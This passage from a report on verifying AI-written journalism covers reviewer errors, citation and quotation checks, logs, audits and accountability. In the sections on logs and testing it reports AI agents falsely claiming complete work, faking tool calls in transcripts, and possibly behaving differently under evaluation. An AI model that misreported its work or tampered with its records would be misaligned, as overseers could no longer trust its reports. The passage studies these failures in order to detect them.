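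Two reviewers can work separately and still make correlated errors, meaning they tend to miss the same items. They are unlikely to both miss an item through chance lapses in attention, but much more likely to do so when something about the item itself causes the miss.

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate how much misses depend on chance and how much on the display. The researchers asked people to look for a letter T among many Ls and showed them every display twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. Someone who missed 30 percent of the Ts would miss the same one twice only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) if misses were pure chance, and 30 percent of the time if the display alone determined them. The results for 34 people were about 20 percent of the way from the first figure to the second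 when the T stood apart from other letters, and 30 percent of the way when it was in a cluster.

These results support using a second reader. Applied to the illustrative example, they imply that about 3 errors would escape, which is much closer to the independent result of 1.8 than to 6. But Wolfe and his colleagues tested the same person twice, and two different people might miss fewer of the same letters. The letters were also clearly visible. In an earlier experiment they describe, with targets on a background resembling a mammogram, people were more likely to miss the faint targets both times.

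An invented quotation that sounds right is an extreme case of a faint target, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Suppose that 14 of the 20 false claims look odd and the other 6 look normal. A good reader catches the 14, and more good readers who see only the same page catch the same 14. If the second reviewer opens the sources instead and catches 70 percent of the remaining 6, only 1.8 escape. The independent result in the table is therefore realistic for this kind of error only if the second reviewer has different evidence.

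### Nine minutes a story

All these calculations assume that the reviewer has time to check. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that one byline appeared on at least 52 articles on the business site Quartz on 8 October. The subjects ranged from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Waugh describes the reporter as heavily aided by AI and estimates the likely output at about 20,000 words a day.

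If one person handled all 52 articles in an eight-hour day, each would get just over nine minutes, including the time to choose the subject, run the tool and publish the result. Even if the reporter spent all of that time checking, an article with ten claims would get about 55 seconds per claim. The nurses in Westbrook's study took 6.4 minutes to double-check a single dose. Discover magazine gave its checkers hours for items shorter than the average Quartz article, which was about 385 words. Waugh's report doesn't establish how long the reporter worked or whether anyone else read the articles, but one person couldn't thoroughly check 52 articles in any plausible working day.

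Higher output can let more errors through because it adds claims and leaves the reviewer less time for each. Suppose the newsroom with 1,000 claims doubles its output without hiring anyone, and its hurried reviewer now catches 50 percent of false claims instead of 70. The number of false claims that get through rises from 6 to 20.

Programmers face a similar problem. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies in which AI assistants sped up individual coding tasks by more than 50 percent, but the code they produced needed more rounds of review than code written by people. When reviewers also had AI help, they raised more minor issues but no more serious ones, which can make a review look more thorough than it is.

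Research on how well people check AI-written text is still thin. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps researchers write literature reviews. It pauses at several points until the user approves its output. In late 2025, 63 people, mostly researchers and students, tried it for about 15 minutes each. Afterwards, 35 percent rated their trust in the AI-generated summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5, assuming no further human checking. People who expected the system to save more time tended to report more trust.

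The study asked people about their trust but did not count the errors they caught, so it can't show how often reviewers miss errors. It does suggest that some people won't feel a need to check even when their approval is required.

### AI models as second reviewers

A model doesn't get tired, and it can read 52 articles in much less than a day. How much it adds as a reviewer depends on how many errors it finds that the first reviewer missed.

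Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus, each in a new session without the original conversation, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7 percent. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test, found, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Even the best combination of models missed about 65 of the 150 errors.

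Two sessions of different models overlapped less in the errors they found (37 to 46 percent) than two sessions of the same model did (52 percent). But models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more correlated, so a second model may add less as models improve, even though each one catches more by itself.

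Models can also trust a tool too much, as the students did in the flight simulator. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked 11 model configurations to look for security flaws in code, with notes from an automatic code-analysis program. Some notes were false, stating either that the code contained a safety check when it didn't (a false assurance) or that a check was missing when it was there (a false alarm). Compared with true notes about the same parts of the code, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

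Claas Relotius had exploited the same weakness in Der Spiegel's checker. A reviewer warned about a problem has something specific to look for, but one assured that the work is sound may see no need to look. If one model labels a false quotation "verified", a second model that sees the label may be less likely to catch the error.

Telling models to be more careful has had uneven results. Liu and Gao's best instruction, which presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify, seemed to help at first but failed when they repeated the test on new code. They got better results by having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had turned out to be false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant.

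Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had more success with a simple instruction, though from a very low starting point. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 research papers containing 145 planted errors, such as a number in the summary that contradicted the results. They found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when also told to cross-check the paper. In half of the reviews based on text alone, the models also hallucinated descriptions of figures they had never received. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

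The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors.

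Among the human reviewers and organisers who responded, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. That difference is useful in a second reviewer, since two reviewers with different weaknesses catch more than two with the same ones. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The survey was voluntary and recorded opinions, so it does not measure the miss rate. The researchers also planted errors in published papers, and their system caught substantially more of them than a model given a simple request for a review.

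Unlike Alharbi's set-up, the conference's system could gather evidence from outside the paper. It examined each paper in several stages, and could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. A model that just rereads an article is judging whether it sounds plausible, so it may be especially likely to miss a false sentence that another model wrote to sound plausible.

Such a system would be worth having even if it caught only half of the false claims that reached it. In the illustrative example, it would reduce the 6 escaped errors to 3 for very little money. But the human reviewer might relax. If knowing about the AI check lowered the reviewer's catch rate from 70 to 45 percent, 11 false claims would reach the model and 5.5 would escape, so nearly all of the gain would be lost.

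### When a second check adds something

A second reviewer helps most when they have evidence the first did not use. For a quotation, this means opening the recording or original document, or contacting the speaker. If a newsroom has two editors and limited time, it would usually do better to have one read the article and the other check its sources than to have both read the article. Likewise, a cheaper model with access to the source may be more useful than a stronger one that sees only the draft.

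The second reviewer should also record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. Westbrook's nurses rarely worked this way, and Skitka's pairs couldn't, because both members saw the aid's answer. Research on software inspection suggests that reviewers can work apart with little loss. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study by Votta in which people found most defects while preparing alone, not in the meeting where they went through the code together. With an AI checker, the editor would list the claims that need checking and only then open the model's report. This matters most when the report is clean, because a clean report reassures the editor. Islam and colleagues point to experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces designed to make people think for themselves reduced their reliance on AI. People liked those interfaces less than the easier ones, so a newsroom should expect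 some complaints.

An error that a reviewer notices still escapes if editors publish the text unchanged. This can happen whenever the reviewer, like Rolling Stone's fact-checker, has no power to hold the text. In the example, a second reviewer who notices 70 percent of the 6 remaining errors will raise 4.2 of them. If editors act on only half of these objections, 3.9 errors escape, as many as when the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's verdict half the time.

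Editors have a reason to be wary of giving every reviewer a veto. When errors are rare, most objections can be wrong even if the reviewer is good. Suppose the first reviewer in the example catches 14 of the 20 false claims but also objects to 5 percent of the 980 true ones. That makes 49 mistaken objections, so fewer than a quarter of all the objections are right. An editor who has seen several prove groundless may start to dismiss objections without checking them. It would be better to let the reviewer hold a claim until somebody produces the source. For a true quotation with a recording, this might take a minute. If nobody can find a source, the editor has a good reason to cut the quotation.

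## Which newsroom checks work on AI output

How much checking AI output needs depends on how often it is wrong, and recent measurements differ widely. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest studies of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and sourcing problems in 31 percent. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeats both figures. A fifth of the answers contained major inaccuracies, such as hallucinated details or outdated information.

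A later audit gave better results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News stories. The best three answered 93 to 96 percent correctly, and the six together got about 12 percent wrong. But the questions were multiple choice, and accuracy fell by 16 or 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. The EBU's journalists also marked answers down for poor sourcing and missing context, which the Stanford score didn't measure, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much chatbots improved between the audits. The audit's paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), calls its test a best case because BBC stories are easy to find on the web.

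Other ways of looking things up also produce errors. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test for the American broadcaster NPR in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

### A paragraph with three citations

Suppose that a model writes this paragraph for a follow-up to the imaginary story about the Mill Street bridge:

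> Steel bridges of this type rarely last more than 60 years, according to a 2019 paper in the Journal of County Bridges. A state university study found that closing a bridge costs nearby shops 30 percent of their trade. "We asked for the money to replace those beams in 2016," the county engineer told the council on 4 March, according to the minutes.

Neither the 2019 paper nor its journal exists. The university study is real, but it reports that 30 percent of shopkeepers expected to lose trade and did not measure actual losses. The minutes contain the engineer's words exactly as quoted. The three sentences citing these sources sound equally plausible, so an editor who only reads them has no reason to doubt one more than another.

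### Opening the cited source

A model can attach a link or reference to each claim, much as a magazine writer annotates copy for the fact-checker. The reviewer then has to check whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

Software can easily test whether a source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined links supplied by ten AI models and research tools. Between 3 and 13 percent were hallucinated, meaning that the page did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of it. They then wrote a short program that tests links and let three models use it while answering questions. The share of dead links fell from 5–16 percent to under 1 percent. A weaker model also ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.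 Newsrooms would therefore do better to block dead links with software than to trust the model to remove them.

People who don't look references up miss most of the hallucinated ones. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from scientific papers and estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated ones entered four large collections in 2025. They estimated that 79 percent of the non-existent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed a set of biology preprints into journals and found that 85 percent of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing. They had detected these references by searching for the titles, which a journal editor could also have done.

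An empty search result is a reason to ask for the document, but it doesn't prove that the source is fabricated. The first automatic search by Zhao and colleagues failed to match about 5 percent of references, and more than two-thirds of those were non-academic sources or titles that the software had misread. In the bridge paragraph, a search finds neither the paper nor the journal, and nobody can produce a copy, so the editor cuts the sentence.

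The university study passes this test, and the harder job is to find out whether it says what the model claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and then compared each cited claim with the page behind its link. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
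| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reviewer who checked only that a linked page was on the right topic, such as bridge closures, would have approved many of the unsupported claims in those reports. The figures may somewhat understate the share of supported claims. An AI judge made the comparisons, and the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. Letting the models search more made the problem worse. When the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent.

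A second model that could do this comparison would save a lot of time. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested models on American legal documents, where a citation often names the exact page of an earlier case. The models caught at least 93 percent of the false citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught between 37 and 61 percent of the errors in court opinions. GPT-5, for example, accepted a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos as support for a statement about reading remarks in context, and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something it does not. Instructing the models to check the page itself raised the catch rate by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also made them reject more sound citations.

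A model's explanation of why a source supports a claim is therefore poor evidence that it does. It would be better for the model to show the reviewer the passage it relied on. For the bridge paragraph, that passage mentions what shopkeepers expected, and a reviewer who reads it will see the error within a minute.

GPT-5.1 supplied an average of 46 links per answer in one of Rao and colleagues' tests, so spending two minutes on each link would take more than an hour and a half. CJR's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?* asks whether a journalist who has a tool analyse 50 pages of documents must then read all 50. The journalist can check the tool's claims by reading only the passages behind them, but this won't show what the tool left out.

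Opening the source a chatbot used also doesn't reveal whether a better source disagrees. In the Stanford audit, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7 percent, but the chatbot found an English-language industry website that gave 10 to 12 percent and answered 10. A reviewer who opened that website would have found support for the answer.

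### Matching quotations word for word

A newspaper editor can compare a quotation with a recording, though many magazines never asked their checkers to do so. For AI output, a program can search the original text for the quoted words, which is far more reliable than asking a model whether the quotation is genuine. Verma looked at the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 had accepted and that included a quotation. In 92 percent of them, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page, so a text search would have flagged them.

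Models vary a lot in how faithfully they quote, even when given the original text. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which models extracted parents' concerns from interview transcripts to help plan their children's education. About 95 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations matched the transcript exactly, but only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's did, or 59 percent ignoring punctuation differences. The test used only ten transcripts, and the instructions asked for the parents' own words without saying that quotations had to be exact. The result still supports Benj Edwards's account of how a paraphrase from ChatGPT ended up inside quotation marks at Ars Technica, although he had given ChatGPT the full text.

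Requiring a quotation to match its source exactly can be too strict. In *GRACE* (2026), which concerns questions about Canadian law, a model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. Lawyers also quote this way, but a simple search would have classed these quotations as fabricated. *GRACE* therefore also accepted quotations whose separate pieces all appeared word for word in the law. This is reasonable for statutes but riskier for speech, because joining halves of different sentences can reverse a speaker's meaning.

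A loose match creates the opposite problem. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how original a research paper is, checks its own quotations with a similarity score:

Similarity = 2 × matching words ÷ total words in both texts

If a mayor says a 21-word sentence that includes "not" and a model's quotation drops only that word, the two versions still get a similarity score of about 0.98 (2 × 20 matching words ÷ 41 total words). OpenNovelty's pass mark is 0.6, although its final score also takes other factors into account. A newsroom should use loose matching only to find the right passage, and then have a person check every difference.

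The original also has to be independent of the model. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions that Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, invented content in transcripts of medical conversations. A reporter who checked a quotation against such a transcript would not catch the invented words. To check a spoken quotation, the reviewer should listen to the few seconds of recording that contain it.

In the bridge paragraph, a search of the council's minutes finds the engineer's sentence. The search does not help verify the other two citations, because neither contains a quotation.

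### Calling the person quoted

Contacting the person quoted is most useful when a quotation has no public original. Nicholas Hune-Brown exposed "Victoria Goldiee" by writing to the people in her articles, which a search engine could not have done. A reviewer can check quotations in AI output the same way, using contact details they find independently of the model. An AI agent could send the emails, but the reviewer would need to read the replies and not just the agent's account of them.

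The caller also has to ask when the source said the words and to whom. A source who is asked only whether a quotation is accurate may decide whether they agree with it instead of whether they said it. Elaine Sutherland thought the words that Goldiee had attributed to her were the sort of thing she might say, and models are very good at producing plausible quotations. Questions about when and to whom are much harder to answer if the interview never took place.

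Calls take longer than any other check before publication, so a newsroom should save them for private quotations and claims that could hurt somebody. They can also help with numbers. The researcher who ran the university study could explain in one short call that her 30 percent refers to shopkeepers' expectations. She might also, unlike a text search, suggest a study that did measure lost trade.

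### Logs instead of notebooks

A reporter's notes help an editor reconstruct how a claim got into a story. The equivalent for a model is a log of the pages it opened and the searches and commands it ran. The software that runs the model should write this log, because a model's description of its own work in a final report is no more independent than the notes Stephen Glass wrote to support his stories.

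Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how far models' claims about their work can diverge from what they did. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and usually ran each job 20 times per model. All the files were short enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers used the logs to see which files the model had opened, and counted a file as opened even if the model saw only one line of it.

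The model left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Models that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for models that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, so these rates don't apply to every task. But even the best model gave a misleading report in 59 percent of its incomplete runs.

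Users report the same thing outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 accounts of agents claiming actions they had not performed. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, and its user learned only later that it had left one unchanged.

*AgentSWE* (2026) suggests that a reviewer with little time should check claims of completed work first. The study asked models to build and improve other AI agents, then compared the models' final reports with the logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it makes sense to believe "I could not open this source" more readily than "I have verified all the sources".

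A log can show that a page reached the model, but not that the model used it correctly. An agent described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) passed 225 tests and reported "Done". Its test log was accurate, but it had sent the finished code to the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes another error, in which a research agent reports a real number from its records but attaches it to the wrong experiment. A hasty reviewer who searched the log for the number would find it and miss the error.

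A model may also be able to tamper with its log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, and some agents had expected a scoring system to read them. So a newsroom should store its logs where the model can't write to them.

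The log for the bridge paragraph shows that the model opened the council's minutes, read only a short summary of the university study and never opened anything resembling the 2019 paper. Software could flag the last two citations before an editor saw the draft, which would save time, but the editor would still have to read the study.

### Complaints after publication

If the paragraph runs unchanged, nobody will complain about the paper, because it has no authors. The university researcher might complain if she sees the article and thinks it's worth the trouble. In Scott Maier's study, only about a tenth of the sources who found factual errors in a story had asked for a correction.

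Complaints are an even weaker check on a chatbot that answers readers directly. People mentioned in a newspaper article can read it on the paper's website, as can anyone else who visits. A chatbot usually shows its answer to one person, so Scott Shambaugh would have had no chance to spot false quotations in it. Readers rarely check for themselves either. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

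A button for reporting a bad answer is still worth having, since it takes little effort to provide and some readers know the subject. But readers will mostly report errors they can recognise. A newsroom that uses AI in its articles could find more errors by writing to a sample of the people it mentions, as Maier did, instead of waiting for them to notice mistakes.

### Random audits

The AI version of the page lottery proposed at Der Spiegel is to draw claims at random from everything the model has produced and trace each to its source. If a share *p* of all claims is false, the chance that a sample of *n* claims contains at least one false claim is:

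1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of claims are false, a sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one of them. If an editor checks 300 claims and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, because at that rate a clean sample of 300 would occur only about 5 percent of the time. An audit lets a newsroom estimate its error rate, which it can't do from complaints. It does not correct false claims outside the sample. If the editor accepts every claim that sounds right, the audit will show a low error rate even when many claims are false.

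An audit can also start before release. At the AI conference AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues ran the first 30 percent of papers through the main stages of their reviewing system and inspected the results by hand before processing the rest. A newsroom could do the same with a new model's first week of drafts.

One round of testing may not be enough, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Their first report covers 22 questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about some of the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact had earlier pointed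 out that no independent body was systematically checking these services for the public.

### Correction databases and back-catalogue reviews

For AI errors, a corrections database like the one proposed at The New York Times would also record the model's version, its instructions and the sources it opened. The newsroom can openly rank versions by their mistakes, since this would not hurt anyone's feelings. The Siegal committee would not allow such a ranking of staff.

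The logs can show at which step an error began. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three research systems in which some AI agents search, others take notes, and a lead agent assembles the report from their work. The researchers compared samples of each agent's writing with the material it had received. Agents that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sampled passages. In the AI-Q system, the agent that turned search results into notes made mistakes in 71 percent, although many of these were missing or incomplete citations, not false statements.

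About 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the lead agent. Hirsch and colleagues therefore told that agent to avoid uncited information and gave it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Together these changes raised the share of properly supported claims by a modest 5 percentage points. The automatic method agreed exactly with human judges on 76 percent of a test sample, so an editor should check some of its entries before acting on them.

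When a serious fault is found in AI output, the newsroom has to decide what to do with everything else the same model version wrote. Sports Illustrated faced a similar decision in 2023, after the website Futurism asked about product reviews by authors who did not exist. The company deleted everything under those bylines, according to CJR. This was quick, but readers never learned which articles were wrong, as they would have from a review of the back catalogue.

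Software makes some of this work much easier than it was for Charles Lane's staff, who went through Glass's articles with coloured pencils. Suppose a faulty version of the model wrote 5,000 articles with three citations each. A program could test all 15,000 links overnight and search every article for the Journal of County Bridges, in case the model had cited it again. At five minutes a citation, one person would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, to check whether each source supports its claim. The newsroom could start with the citations whose pages the model never opened. All of this depends on logs of which version wrote each article, which the newsroom can't reconstruct afterwards.

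### What does not carry over from reporters

Newsroom checks rely partly on reporters' fear of being caught, and the random checks proposed at Der Spiegel depended on it. A model has no career to lose, so an audit changes its behaviour only if someone uses the results to retrain, replace or restrict it.

Retraining has not reliably stopped models from making false claims. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI tried to reduce such claims in its o3 model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that training rewards reports that look complete because the grading system can't always detect whether the model did the work.

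Editors also learn which reporters to trust. A long record of accurate stories is reasonable evidence about the next one, though it can mislead, as the case of Claas Relotius shows. A model's record is less informative if it comes from easier claims. The Stanford researchers changed one detail in some of their questions to introduce a subtle falsehood. Four chatbots that had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on the altered ones. Seeing a chatbot answer 100 simple questions correctly would have given a newsroom little warning of this drop. Newsrooms should keep separate records for different kinds of claims, such as dates, quotations and statistics from reports.

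Jayson Blair's errors affected the stories he wrote, but thousands of newsrooms may use the same model and get the same mistake from it. Agreement from a second copy of the model is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the two copies are likely to make the same errors. Disagreement is more useful, because if the answer changes each time the question is repeated, the model is guessing. This happened when Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday.

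### What testing can do that an interview with a reporter cannot

In other ways, a model is easier to check than a reporter. Lane could not have had Glass write "Hack Heaven" 20 times under observation, but Smyth and colleagues tested each of their models in a very similar way. Before a newsroom relies on a model, researchers can change one fact in a question and see whether the answer changes, or plant an error and count how often the model finds it. A complete log also records more than a reporter's notebook, including the pages the model opened but did not use.

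Newsrooms have a strong reason to use models where mistakes are easy to test for, but they benefit only if they run the tests and keep the logs. Tests can also make a model look better than it is. Smyth and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being evaluated, so audits should include ordinary work. A developer may also update the model after the tests, leaving the newsroom with results for a version it no longer uses.

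### Mathematics, where software can check the proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) says they came from a model the company had not released. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and corrected 14 within 24 hours (Actu Alt Plus, *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA*, 2026).

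About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Other mathematicians can run the check without access to the unreleased model. Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the English statement in the manuscript, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. For the other 55 percent, nearly 400 manuscripts, readers have to follow the argument themselves.

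Most news claims can't be proved this way, because their truth depends on events outside the text. The engineer's quotation comes closest, since software can confirm that the sentence appears in the minutes. But that only establishes what the minutes record him as saying. To find out whether the county asked for the money in 2016, a reporter would have to look for the budget request.

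## Who should answer for a false AI claim

Some false claims will get past any set of checks. Editorial responsibility is the duty of a named person or publisher to answer for them. The 2005 committee at The New York Times divided this duty by role. Writers would answer for every fact and their editors for overall accuracy and standards, while copy editors would check error-prone facts as time allowed.

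The committee added some practical rules. Copy editors had to consult the writer about every factual change. Writers had to read the edited version, including headlines and captions, when practical. Anyone on staff who noticed a possible error had to tell a responsible editor, even after publication. The committee wanted these rules stated explicitly because many staff members still thought fact-checking was someone else's job.

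AI makes that belief easier to hold. The 2005 rule is based on the assumption that writers know where their facts came from. On the AI rewrite desk in Cleveland, a reporter gathers the material, a model writes the story and an editor checks it. If the model adds a wrong number, the reporter didn't write it and the editor may assume it came from the reporter. The simplest way to adapt the rule is to treat whoever hands in a model's text as its writer, with the same duty to answer for every fact.

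### Who paid for past failures

| Case | Writer | Editors and checkers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet Cooke, 1981 | Resigned | No dismissals | Returned the Pulitzer |
| Stephen Glass, 1998 | Dismissed; California refused him a law licence in 2014 | No dismissals | Apologised to readers |
| Jayson Blair, 2003 | Resigned | The two top editors resigned five weeks later | Created new posts, including a public editor |
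| Rolling Stone, 2014 | Lost her contract; a jury found her liable for $2 million, which the magazine had agreed to cover | The managing editor left in 2015; the article's editor was still in a senior post in July 2016 | Found liable for $1 million; settled three lawsuits |
| Claas Relotius, 2018 | Confessed and left | The checker left at his own request; two editors lost promotions | Published a severe report on itself |
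| Ars Technica, 2026 | Lost his job | None announced | Retracted the article and apologised |
| Peter Vandermeersch, 2026 | Suspended | None announced | His former paper investigated and published the results |

In every case the writer lost a job, a contract or a position, but the consequences for editors varied a lot. The New York Times lost its two top editors, though many of their staff were already unhappy with how they ran the newsroom. Rolling Stone's managing editor, Will Dana, left in the summer of 2015, a few months after the Columbia report.

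It seems broadly fair that the four writers who knowingly invented things lost their jobs. The same outcome is harder to defend in the AI cases. By his own account, Benj Edwards made a careless mistake while ill, but he lost his job just as Glass did. Dismissal is also a poor measure of responsibility, because an employer can dismiss a reporter much more easily than it can admit that its own checks were inadequate.

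Nowak and Altmeppen (2020), in *Verantwortung erfolgreich delegiert* ("Responsibility successfully delegated"), examined how German media assigned blame for the Relotius scandal. They collected 91 articles published between 19 December 2018, when the scandal broke, and the end of April 2019. The articles came from Der Spiegel, four other leading newspapers and weeklies, and three publications that cover the media. For each of 802 statements, they recorded who held whom responsible, and for what.

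Of the 206 statements about who was responsible for falsifying facts, 89.9 percent named Relotius, 2.9 percent named Der Spiegel, and 1 percent named its checking department. Relotius did falsify the articles, so the differences between speakers are more informative than these totals. Falsification accounted for 31.6 percent of the statements from Der Spiegel's side but only 15.6 percent of those from media critics, who more often blamed the profession's glorification of reportage.

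Der Spiegel's side also favored the magazine when discussing who had exposed the fraud, crediting it in 39 of 59 statements, including 23 that referred to the commission of inquiry. It named Juan Moreno, who had gathered the evidence partly at his own expense, in 8.5 percent of the statements. It mostly said the magazine should have checked the facts, but often singled out the checking department.

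Nowak and Altmeppen conclude that the magazine used Relotius's guilt to protect its own credibility, though they acknowledge that it showed some self-criticism and warn that their numbers are small. Their sample also ends a month before the commission's final report, which was much more critical of the editors. The study is therefore best read as evidence about an organisation's first reaction, and the publisher's first reaction is all the public has for most of the AI errors of 2025 and 2026.

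### The signer, the organisation and the developer

One position is that whoever signs off a text answers for all of it, whatever tool produced it. This makes it clear who is responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The editors of "Jimmy's World", for example, each took comfort from the others' approval, which a single signer can't do. The signer is also the last person able to stop a false claim, and knowing they will have to answer for it gives them a reason to check.

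But a signature doesn't give the signer more time or evidence. In the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change how they performed.

A second position is that the organisation should answer, because it sets the workload, chooses the tools and keeps the money they save. Suppose a publisher gives one editor 300 AI-written claims a day, of which 2 percent are false, and enough time to trace 100 of them to their sources. Even an editor who catches every false claim among those 100 will let an average of four through each day. The editor can't prevent this by taking more care, but the publisher could by hiring two more editors or publishing less.

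Holding an organisation responsible risks leaving nobody in it feeling responsible. After "A Rape on Campus", Rolling Stone's editors accepted that they had failed but said their system didn't need to change. A publisher may also respond to every failure by writing another policy.

Others argue that the developer of the model shares responsibility for failures it knows about. A developer can run a model thousands of times to measure how often it invents quotations, a test few newsrooms can afford. It can also design the product to mark which words are copied exactly from a source, which would help every newsroom that uses the model. The argument is strongest when the developer knows a failure rate and doesn't publish it.

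Developers can reply that they never see the article, don't decide to publish it and warn users that the model makes mistakes. The first two points are good, but the warning is a weaker defence because Skitka's flight simulator experiment suggests that people who know a tool can be wrong still follow it. An editor would know what to check if the warning were more specific, such as "This model misquotes 1 in 20 sentences when it summarises a speech".

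These positions are easier to combine than they look, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A reporter can be fully responsible for not opening a source while the publisher is fully responsible for a workload that made opening every source impossible.

### Moral crumple zones

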